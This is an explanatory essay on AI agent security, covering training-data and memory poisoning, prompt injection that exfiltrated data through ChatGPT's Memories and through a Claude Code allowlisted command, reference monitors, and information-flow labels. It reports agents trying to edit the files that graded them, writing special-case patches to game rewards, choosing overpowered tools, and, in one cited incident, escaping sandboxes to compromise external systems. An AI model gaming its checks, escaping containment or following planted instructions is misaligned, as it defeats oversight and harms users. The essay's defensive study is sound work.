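In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned training data that is much harder to detect than documents full of gibberish, which a filter could easily catch. They told one model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion, looked like ordinary training data for concise replies.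 Other models trained on these answers nevertheless began to name the target when asked for their favourites.

The table gives results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each figure is the share of 50 such questions on which the model named the target. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the results when the team only removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

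| Target | Random tenth removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack and target | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged clean ones at about the same rate. None of the eleven defences of this kind that the team tried reliably stopped the attack. Questioning the trained model directly revealed something odd in the simple version of the attack, but worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. In principle, an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical test will find.

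Draganov and colleagues tested opinions rather than programming, and they normally used datasets in which every example was poisoned. The effect depended on the poisoned share, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, so a stranger with a handful of bug reports could hardly do this to the maintenance agent.

The agent later trains on patches it wrote itself, so a quirk in this week's model could pass to next week's through patches with nothing visibly wrong in them. This experiment did not test such a loop with code, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a clean scan of the training set as proof that the next model will be sound.

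Repairing a model after training may sometimes work better than filtering. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a defence against backdoors that corrupt a model's reasoning, uses extra fine-tuning to teach the model to resist them. In the main tests, it reduced the attack success rate from over 80% to below 1%, even with triggers that the fine-tuning had not included. But a company would have to suspect this kind of backdoor before choosing a repair designed for it.

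### The Biba rule

If screening can't reliably tell good content from bad, the company can judge content by where it came from. Ken Biba worked out rules for this in 1977, based on the idea that nothing trustworthy should depend on anything less trustworthy. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level, and a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. Security engineers shorten this to "no read down, no write up".

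According to Young's *Foundations of Computer Security* lecture notes, Biba proposed three policies, and people who refer to "Biba" usually mean this strict one. It reverses the rules of the Bell–LaPadula model, which protects secrets by forbidding programs to read above their level or write below it.

Suppose the company gives its maintainers' instructions level 3, the agent level 2 and public bug reports level 1. The strict rule forbids the agent to edit the maintainers' instructions, which is sensible. But it also forbids the agent to read public bug reports, so the agent couldn't use them to find bugs to fix.

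Biba's "low-water mark" policy is more forgiving. The agent may read the report, but its level then falls to the lower of the two:

new level of the agent = min(level of the agent, level of what it read) = min(2, 1) = 1

Anything the agent writes afterwards is also at level 1, so it can't put a note into a memory reserved for level 2. Under the same policy, if one patch among 300 is at level 1, the model trained on them drops to level 1, and so does every model descended from it, because levels never rise. A learning agent therefore needs a trusted person or check that can raise the level of a particular item. For patches, the maintainer does this by accepting them, so careless acceptance removes the protection.

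Biba's remaining option, the ring policy, lets a program read anything. According to course notes from Purdue University, this policy assumes that the program processes its inputs correctly. Anyone who connects an agent to the public web without labels is in effect making the same assumption. It doesn't hold for language models, because they can mistake text in a document for an instruction.

### When memory counts as trusted: the ChatGPT case

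A vulnerability in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers shows what happens without such a rule. The app's Memories feature stored facts about the user for later conversations. An attacker could plant instructions in a document or website, and ChatGPT saved them to Memories when it read the text. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled, even after the user closed the document.

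*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, analyses the case as a breach of three old principles. It treats Memories as part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold, because Memories was presumably meant as a trusted record of what the user wanted. Outside text should therefore never have been able to alter it. The app also had more privilege than it needed, since it could contact any server at any time. Finally, nothing stopped private information from flowing to an untrusted server.

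In Biba's terms, level 1 text went into level 3 storage, and the app then read it back as if the user had written it. The maintenance agent would make the same mistake if it saved the stranger's advice as a plain note, because a week later "use this library for invoices" would look just like a lesson from its own experience.

### Attack rates on memory, with and without defences

Earlier experiments reported that attackers could store false memories in an agent more than 95% of the time and change its behaviour more than 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that those figures came largely from idealised settings. Later work in 2026 covered more models and more realistic attacks.

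Three studies of memory poisoning measured different things, so their figures can be compared only within each study. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, and counted how often an assistant stored a false memory about its user. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten models and counted how often a poisoned memory later produced the answer the attacker wanted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) counted harmful actions, such as payments, across eight models.

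| Study and target | No defence | Defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | Refined warnings in the system prompt | 1.2%, or 15.2% when the attack adapted |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | The same | 6.2%, or 64.6% when the attack adapted |
| Gao and colleagues, average of ten models | 62.55% | Consistency check before storing | 20.09% |
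| Gao and colleagues, average of ten models | 62.55% | Several defences combined | 10.7% |
| Louck, direct attack | 84% | Scoring the content | 0% |
| Louck, disguised attack | 68% | Scoring the content | 68% |
| Louck, either attack | 84% or 68% | Labels tied to origin | 0% |

An attack that plants a false memory works only if the agent later retrieves the memory and acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents retrieved memories at least 90% of the time when the later conversation was on a related topic, and at most 18% of the time when it wasn't. They also took some attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 out of 25 succeeded on each.

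Results from adaptive attacks matter most for judging the prompt warnings. When the attack could adjust to the warnings, it succeeded about ten times as often against Kimi-K2.6.

Checks at the moment of storage have a different weakness, in that they miss disguised attacks more often than open ones. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the consistency check cut the success rate of single, openly harmful memories from about 45% to 5%. With the check in place, attackers succeeded more often by splitting the poison into several innocent-looking notes (23%) or by writing a note that mattered only in a particular later situation (28%). The stranger could use the first method by mentioning the library in one report, praising its speed in another and giving its address in a third, and a scanner that reads one note at a time would find little wrong with any of them.

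The position of a filter also matters. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), filters that checked the user's request missed the poison because it was in a document the agent fetched. Small classifiers that checked the document let it through, although three leading models detected the poison when used as judges. For the maintenance agent, a strong model should screen everything the agent fetches.

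### Labels that stay with the data

In the disguised attacks that Louck tested, the agent might read a web page and save the main point in its own words. The result looks like the agent's own harmless note, so scoring its content gives no reason to block it. Louck's defence applies Biba's idea instead. A monitor outside the model labels each item by the channel it came through, and anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted, however harmless it looks.

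The agent can still read such a note, but it cannot take a consequential action because of it unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action. For the maintenance agent, the stranger's library would remain a suggestion until a maintainer approved adding it. Allowing confirmation also keeps the system useful. When Louck removed this option, agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. The defence does not stop untrusted notes from influencing ordinary answers.

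The 0% result depends on correct labels, which Louck assumes. If an attacker takes over a channel that the monitor trusts, the channel's output still gets a trusted label. Labels must also be protected from tampering. *MemLineage* (2026) presents a defence that attaches labels to memory entries so that they last across sessions. It criticises a rival system because anyone able to write to the memory store could change its labels.

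In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) go further and trust only what the user typed or confirmed on screen. They proved, with computer-checked proofs for a single user, that under stated assumptions no other remembered value can reach a sensitive tool. They recorded no successful attacks on a benchmark of dormant memory poisoning. But a "trusted" value is one that somebody authorised, and it may still be false. If a maintainer confirms the stranger's library, it becomes trusted, and the agent may use the same value with the same tool again without asking, even for another task.

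### Returning to a clean version

An agent can recreate a bad note after the company deletes it. Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall stored memories, which stopped the attack completely in eight of nine models. In further tests, however, three models rebuilt the instruction from the original documents, and attacks on these models succeeded between 32.5% and 97.5% of the time. If the company deletes the note about the library but leaves the bug report where the agent can find it, the agent may write the note again.

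Restoring a backup can also undo a clean-up. If the company deletes the note on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, the note returns. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system that gives each derived note the lowest authority of its inputs, treats restored checkpoints as a problem that older operating systems with similar labels did not face. The company should therefore keep its list of withdrawn items outside the backup and apply it after every restoration.

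With the provenance record, the company can start from the bug report and find the note, every patch the agent wrote while using it, and each weekend's model trained on those patches. It can then restore the last model that predates those patches and retrain without them. Without the record, it would have to guess which patches were affected or discard months of training data.

### Keeping the reward honest

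The reward signal also needs protection from tampering. Somebody who could edit the record of maintainers' verdicts could mark rejected patches as accepted, and the agent would learn from them as if maintainers had approved them. The tests, the scripts that run them and the stored results need the same protection because the score depends on them.

The agent could itself tamper with its training data, memory and reward. Biba's ban on writing up suggests that the agent should not be allowed to write to anything that determines its own score. But it has to edit tests to do its job, so the company needs two sets of tests. The agent can change the tests in the codebase, while a separate server scores each patch against a copy that the agent cannot alter. New or edited tests are added to that copy only after a second reviewer accepts them. The server signs its results, and the review system records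 each verdict under the maintainer's own login. Researchers have also tried directly blocking an agent from writing to its grading files.

All of this keeps the score accurate, but an accurate score can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the agent can either fix a bug properly or add a special case that handles only the example in the report. These invented figures show how often each kind of patch earns credit:

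| Patch | Passes the tests | Accepted if it passes | Earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Special case | 98% | 88% | 86% |

The special case is shorter and breaks less, so it does slightly better, and training will make the agent more likely to write special cases. Nobody has tampered with a test or a verdict, and every signature is valid. Signing the results only ensures that the training job receives these misleading figures unchanged. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the similar point that enforcing a security policy doesn't establish that it captures what people intended.

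To correct the reward, the company has to change what it measures, for example by adding tests with invoices that did not appear in the report. If the proper fix still passes 90% of the time but the special case passes only 20%, the special case earns credit about 18% of the time (0.20 × 0.88) and training favours the proper fix. Integrity controls then become useful again, along with confidentiality, because the agent could write special cases for the new tests too if it could read them. The company can use the signed records of earlier scores to identify patches that earned credit under the old measure, and somebody should review those patches before the next round of training.

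## Limiting what the agent may do, whatever it has learned

Protecting the training data, memory and reward makes the maintenance agent less likely to learn something harmful, but it will still learn some bad lessons. The company can also limit how the agent acts on them. To do so, it puts a check between the agent and everything the agent can affect, and keeps the rules for that check where training cannot change them.

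### How a reference monitor works

A reference monitor checks every requested action against a policy before the action goes ahead. Security engineers have worked with the idea since the early 1970s, when they worried about people with valid accounts on shared computers who could write and run any program. A learning agent that writes its own scripts is in much the same position as those users.

Suppose the agent wants to run a saved script called "tidy up". *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing, which would go like this:

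1. The agent proposes the action. It cannot run the script itself and can only send a request.
2. The monitor holds the request and works out its effect. Despite its name, the script would overwrite the stored test results.
3. The monitor compares that effect with the policy, which lets the agent write to source code and notes but not to test results.
4. The monitor refuses and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. If the script had only edited source code, the monitor would have let it run and then updated its own record of the system's state.

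Because the monitor keeps that record, a rule such as "no more than three emails per task" can depend on what the agent has already done.

The check is worth little unless it meets three requirements:

- Every action goes through it. If the agent can also reach the server through a forgotten account, the policy makes no difference.
- Nobody can tamper with it. The agent must have no way to edit the policy, the monitor's code or the records the monitor relies on.
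- It is small enough to verify. Engineers have to be able to analyse and test all of it.

Working out an action's effect is usually the hardest step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked a person to approve many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its list of commands that could run without approval mistakenly included a network-testing command whose name didn't suggest that it could carry data. Instructions planted in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and use that command to send them out.

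### Treating the model as untrusted

The same paper, first published in May 2026, argues that designers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, as an operating system already treats every program. The designer bases the security argument on the monitor, the policy and the rest of the trusted computing base. The argument should hold for any model, because it doesn't assume that the model is either well-behaved or hostile.

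Limiting what an agent may do is especially useful when the agent learns. If the case for the maintenance agent's safety does not depend on its weights, a weekend of training cannot invalidate it.

The evidence for distrusting the model is mostly historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist attack, but attackers repeatedly got past their defences. The same has happened with language models, with little extra effort from attackers.

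One objection is that robust models are enough, and that outside controls take engineering time and make the agent slower and less useful. The paper concedes that defences inside the model can stop many attacks. But instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that authorises its own actions depends on how it interprets them. Its behaviour can also vary between runs, or change when an attacker rewords the input. This is a good argument against relying on the model alone, but not against also training models to resist attacks, which the paper supports.

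Another objection is that a capable enough agent will escape from whatever confines it. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker directing them, escaped their isolated environments during internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off. They communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

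The paper replies that the containment was badly built, because it blocked direct connections but let the package service make requests on the agents' behalf. This explains the incident but concedes part of the objection. Nobody can fully verify a large general-purpose program like that service, and a more capable agent will find such gaps sooner. The reply is stronger on repair, because if engineers narrow a fixed policy and enforce it correctly, everything it used to forbid stays forbidden. Retraining a model to fix one fault gives no such assurance about the others.

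A company might want to use a second language model as the monitor, since it could interpret requests that simple rules cannot handle. According to the paper, however, nobody can state precisely which actions such a monitor will allow, and an attacker can craft inputs to fool it too. The second model could still be useful as an extra filter in front of a monitor that engineers can verify.

### A ceiling that learning cannot raise

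*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that keep learning while in use. The operator writes down the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and its authority ceiling, which is the most it may ever do. Software computes a cryptographic hash of this document and recomputes it every time the agent starts, so anybody can check that the ceiling is still the one the operator approved. The hash does not cover the agent's weights, memory or skills, which may change freely.

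The ceiling is a set of permitted kinds of effect, such as reading files or fixing ordinary source code. Changing a test, reading a secret and editing the policy are other kinds, and the operator can leave them out. A program called the verifier estimates which effects an action would have, whatever the agent calls the action. The monitor then applies one rule:

allow the action only if its estimated effects ⊑ the ceiling

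The symbol ⊑ means "uses no more authority than". An action that fixes a bug and also edits a test has both effects, so the monitor refuses it if either effect exceeds the ceiling. The design also requires the verifier to assess combined skills as a whole, because two skills that are harmless alone can do harm together.

The agent may tighten its own limits without asking. Any change that grants a new kind of effect needs the operator's signature, even if the agent gives up something else in exchange. The signature covers the old and new limits, the reason, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse the signature for a different change.

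Qin and colleagues assume that nothing the agent learns can write to the ceiling, the signatures or the monitor. They then prove that, over a run of n checks:

P(the agent ever exceeds its ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

- δ_A(n) is the verifier's error: the chance that, at least once in n checks, it passes an action whose real effects exceed the ceiling.
- δ_impl is the implementation error: the chance that a bug lets an action get around the monitor.
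- δ_hash is the cryptographic error: the chance that somebody substitutes a different ceiling without the hash or signature revealing it.

The proof is that an action can exceed the ceiling only through one of these failures, and the chance that at least one happens is no greater than the sum of their chances. What the agent has learned affects only which actions it proposes. If it has concluded from experience that editing stored test results is harmless, it will propose more forbidden edits and the monitor will block more of them, which wastes time but does not raise the ceiling.

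The result holds however wrong the agent's rules are, but only because δ_A(n) has to cover anything the agent might propose. Retraining can still weaken the evidence for the guarantee. If the company measures the verifier's error on the actions of last month's agent, the figure may be too low for an agent that has since learned to write different kinds of script.

### What the bound means in numbers

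Suppose the verifier wrongly allows an action once in every 100,000 checks, and the agent's work requires 10,000 checks. Then:

δ_A(10,000) ≤ 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.10

The chance that the agent exceeds its ceiling at least once could therefore be as high as about 10%, before adding the other two errors. If the maintenance agent takes 500 actions a day, it reaches 10,000 checks in 20 working days.

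Over a year of 240 working days, the verifier makes 120,000 checks, and the same sum comes to 1.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is no longer informative. To keep the verifier's share of the yearly risk below 1%, the company would need an error rate of about 1 in 12 million. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 36 million representative checks without an error.

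The actual risk may be much lower than the bound, because most actions the agent proposes are permitted and the verifier cannot wrongly allow a permitted action. But a monitor described as "99.999% accurate" can still make many errors when an agent works at machine speed.

### What happened when small models faced the monitor

Qin and colleagues tested the design on software maintenance tasks much like those in the running example. Two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral and Qwen families, each had to fix a faulty file until a check passed, and were repeatedly told that the check was still failing. Overall, Mistral proposed a forbidden action in 27% of runs and Qwen in 31%. They rarely or never proposed one on tasks they could solve legitimately, but in all 12 runs of its hardest task, each model tried to edit the file that graded it.

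These edits went through only when the monitor was absent, and even then none of them produced a pass. The monitor blocks whatever the verifier classifies as forbidden, so this result follows from the design and depends on the verifier classifying correctly.

The monitor did not make the models much better or worse at the tasks. On one task, Qwen found the proper fix in 12 of 12 runs with the monitor and 9 of 12 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. On its hardest task, each model found the proper fix in none of 12 runs, with or without the monitor, so blocking the shortcut did not lead the models to learn the proper fix.

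The team also attacked the monitor directly with 32 disguised attempts at forbidden actions, using eight methods for each of four kinds of effect. They tried four versions of the monitor.

| What the monitor examines | Share of forbidden attempts it allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 0.75 |
| Forbidden words in the request | 0.50 |
| The file that the action really refers to | 0.25 |
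| The same, plus the files a program opens while it runs | 0 |

The rate of 0.25 arose because two of the eight methods got past that version every time and the other six never did. An agent that stumbled on a working method could use it repeatedly, and a learning agent could save it as a skill. The strongest version's result of zero out of 32 does not establish that it never fails, because it is unknown how it would perform against untested methods. The working version watches only files that a program opens within its own process, and would need extending to cover other programs that it starts.

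In another experiment, each model read a record of its refused actions and wrote itself a general rule. With its rule, Mistral proposed forbidden actions in none of the new cases instead of 34%, and Qwen in 26% instead of 43%. However, each model had only seven new tasks, and neither result was statistically significant. Rules written from scrambled records, in which the reasons no longer matched the tasks, worked as well or better, so the models had apparently become more cautious in general without learning what was wrong with the refused actions. In a further test, Mistral's rule also led it to avoid 26% of permitted actions that only resembled forbidden ones. Such rules may prevent some wasted proposals, but they are a poor basis for security.

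### How far the guarantee reaches

The 7-billion-parameter models in these experiments are small by current standards, and they cheated clumsily. Qin and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash choose between permitted and forbidden actions, and neither chose a forbidden one, even without a learned rule. The experiments therefore don't show how often a strong model would try to get around the monitor, or how good it would be at doing so.

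The actions were also unusually easy to classify, since most effects depended on which file the agent touched, and a program can check that. When an agent can run any command or write any program, no verifier can determine the effects correctly in every case, because the general problem is undecidable. A cautious monitor can refuse whatever it cannot analyse, but it will then block many useful scripts. Qin and colleagues do not claim to have a sound verifier for open-ended actions.

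Their ceiling also forbids all changes to tests, which would be too strict for the maintenance agent. If the ban covered only the separate copy of the tests used to score patches, the monitor would protect the score but not detect the agent weakening a test in the codebase.

Even a mathematically verified monitor depends on things its proof does not cover. The main part of *Agenra* (2026), for example, is a small program with computer-checked proofs, but its users must still trust the compiler and the application's descriptions of what each tool does. If a staff directory returns the wrong address, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and approve a message to the wrong person.

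### Permissions that change with the task

A ceiling limits the most an agent may ever do, which is far more than it needs at any one moment. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older kind of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two tools that read to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be safer, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

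When an agent needs more permissions than it has, it can ask a person for approval. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. Perhaps most of the requests were reasonable, or perhaps people had stopped reading them. Either way, when people approve requests this often, the system needs other safeguards too.

Software can try to predict which permissions an agent needs from the task description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 100 tasks from a fictional company. Limits based on the employee's role removed 27.9% of all permissions, including necessary ones, weighted by how dangerous they were. Adding a small model that predicted each task's needs raised the figure to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they required, more than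 twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. Someone who can alter the task description can also cause the model to grant too many permissions.

*Trident* (2026) describes a more careful design with layered policies. An administrator writes a root policy that neither the agent nor its user can change. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model writes a narrower policy for the task based on the user's request, and a conventional program checks that this policy stays within the root policy. If the language model makes a mistake, the task's permissions may be too broad, but never broader than the administrator allowed.

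Some rules have blanks that the monitor fills in later from trusted records. For example, a rule might allow a single payment of up to 5,000 dollars to a supplier on file. An email can indicate which supplier to pay, but the account number must come from the supplier's record, so a false number in the email has no effect. If the agent needs to take an action that the root policy permits but the task policy does not, the user can approve that exact action once. On a new set of 45 tasks, agents using *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks while under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person handled approvals.

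A rule could limit the maintenance agent to one patch, made to whichever repository is named in the bug tracker. This works only if outsiders cannot edit that entry.

Permissions also need to end. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the reason for granting it has gone.

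Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions for a limited time and charging them to a budget. The price rises as the agent approaches a combination that it must never hold, such as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. If φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the agent already has or is asking for, the price is multiplied by:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

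The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three permissions and 3 for an agent with two. The system refuses to grant the third. An agent that has read private data still counts as having access after the permission expires, because the data may remain in its context. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal, and an administrator sets the values by judgement rather than by measuring risk.

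The prices are meant to encourage the agent to choose less powerful tools, which current agents often fail to do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models a choice of tools in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool was always enough. Six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, mostly after other tools had failed: it chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one lesser tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced the rate of such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. The labels help, but limits must still be enforced from outside the model. A learning agent may get worse, because if powerful tools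 fail less often, training on successful work will favour them.

The company also has to decide which permissions to remove. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest starting from the agent's mistakes. The company would test the agent on realistic tasks, list the permissions each wrong answer would need to cause harm, and remove those the right answer does not need. This takes little effort and is specific to the job, but a retrained agent may make different mistakes, so the company would have to repeat the exercise.

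### Budgets for accumulated risk

A series of permitted actions can also cause harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to restart a service. A planted log entry leads it to restart the service repeatedly, so nobody can use it. Because each restart is allowed, a monitor that checks one action at a time does not flag them.

RATION addresses this by adding up what the agent does during a task. Before the task begins, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as an approved recipient or a maximum amount to spend. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks, which supplies a list of suitable tools and sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one normal run in 20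 would exceed it. During the task, a conventional program does all the checking.

The program blocks any action that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool not on the list. If the agent exceeds a threshold, the program only holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. If the maintenance agent's threshold is 40 changes per task, it rises to 60 after one warning and to about 300 after five. A persistent agent can therefore keep going unless the company has the program call a person, as Du and colleagues recommend when one is available.

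They tested RATION against planted instructions on four benchmarks. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without RATION, then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
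| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences in the comparison did better on both security and usefulness. A filter that restricted the agent's tools reduced the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

Most of the improvement came from the limits in the user's request. On AgentDyn, those limits alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered the rate to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. The thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the part of DTap where the team repeated this test, the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks further.

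The programming results are less encouraging for the maintenance agent. In DTap's coding tasks, RATION cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 35.3%. One likely reason so many still succeeded is that coding agents use tools that accept free-form commands, which Du and colleagues acknowledge are harder to regulate. In the telecoms tasks, attacks designed against RATION succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. All of the successful attacks designed against RATION relied on altered tool descriptions, and restoring the trusted descriptions reduced their success rate to 1.2%.

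Counting actions can also help when nobody is attacking. In 12 tasks where a web page was missing, an undefended agent often searched places it should not have, and 83.3% of runs were unsafe, compared with none with RATION. The sample is small, but the problem is realistic for an agent that has learned to persist until a task is done.

If the company recalculates the thresholds from recent logs after each weekend's training, an agent that gradually makes more edits will raise them. If the company never recalculates them, they will reflect how an older version of the agent behaved. A sensible compromise is to require a person's approval before any threshold goes up, as with the ceiling.

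### Harm that no permission rule can catch

Some actions look acceptable until later events show that they are harmful. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately will either block legitimate work or let some attacks through. It proposes holding an action's effects in a separate area and releasing them once there is enough information to judge them. The maintenance agent, for example, could make all its changes in a copy of the codebase, and they would reach the live service only after the whole set had passed its checks. This works for patches but not for actions that can't be delayed, such as sending an urgent email.

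Budgets and delays help only if somebody can describe the harm in terms that a monitor can check. A limit of five test edits a week would slow an agent that weakens tests, but one bad edit may be enough to hide a serious defect. Even if the monitor sent every test edit to the second reviewer, the agent could still write a new test that looks thorough but checks nothing important. Detecting this requires knowing what the billing software is supposed to do, which is too much to build into a monitor small enough to verify.

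## Tracking where information goes and what it influences

A budget for accumulated risk may not stop a leak that takes only two permitted actions. The maintenance agent is allowed to read the passwords its tests need and to reply to people on the public bug tracker. If it copies a password into a reply, it leaks the password without exceeding its permissions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a three-step version in which an agent reads a credential, packs it into an archive and uploads the archive to an approved server.

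The permission budget of Parkinson and colleagues would not allow an agent to combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses the common name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta". The maintenance agent needs all three because it reads invoices to reproduce bugs, reads strangers' reports and answers them. The company therefore needs rules about the information itself. Information flow control provides them by labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where it may go and what it may influence.

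### Labels and the rule for combining them

Each piece of data gets a confidentiality label, for who may read it, and an integrity label, for whether to trust it. Anything the agent makes from several inputs takes the most restrictive label on each count. If x and y are the inputs and z is the result:

label of z = label of x ⊔ label of y

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted.

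Labels do nothing until something checks them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put the check just before each tool call and use two basic policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if trusted data alone led to it.
- A message goes out only if every recipient may read everything that went into it.

The second policy on its own would still let a planted instruction trigger a message. It would only limit what the message could reveal.

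### The Bell–LaPadula rule

The best-known confidentiality rule comes from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed it for military computers in the early 1970s. It is the reverse of Biba's rule, so a program may not read data above its own level or write to anything below it. The ban on writing down stops a program with a high clearance from copying secrets to where people without clearance can read them.

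In a version that suits agents, the agent starts at the lowest level and rises as it reads, up to its clearance:

new level of the agent = max(level of the agent, level of what it read)

The agent may then write only to places at its current level or higher. In the example below, public material is at level 0, the company's code at level 1 and customer records at level 2. The agent has clearance for level 2.

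| Step | Action | Level of the source or destination | Agent's level afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a public bug report | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| 2 | Read the billing code | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| 3 | Read a customer's invoice to reproduce the bug | 2 | 2 | Allowed |
| 4 | Reply on the public bug tracker | 0 | 2 | Refused |

The monitor blocks the reply even if it only thanks the reporter, because it can't detect whether the invoice influenced the wording. The agent can't submit its patch either, since the codebase is at level 1. So the rule prevents the leak but also keeps the agent from doing its job.

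### Planning before reading: CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reduces this problem by keeping most data away from the model that makes the decisions. A privileged language model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data. A second, quarantined language model reads that data, has no tools, and can only return values.

If a maintainer asks for an emailed summary of today's bug report, the privileged model writes a short program before the report is opened. The program fetches the report, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to the maintainer. An instruction hidden in the report might corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value and checks the policy before each tool call.

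The weakness is that agents can't plan many tasks without first reading some of the data involved. The maintenance agent, for example, often has to read a report before it knows which files to open.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*. One of their examples leaks whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. In outline, the program starts with two public flags, both true, and then does this:

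1. If the balance is above the threshold, set the first flag to false.
2. If the first flag is still true, set the second flag to false.
3. If the second flag is still true, send an email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so the second flag stays public and the email goes out. When the balance is low, no email goes out. Anyone watching the inbox therefore learns whether the balance is high or low, even though the program never copied it anywhere. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

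Garby and colleagues use a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels along. They have a computer-checked proof that secrets in a program cannot affect its public outputs, although someone could still infer something about the secrets from whether the program finishes.

### Hiding only what would change the label: FIDES

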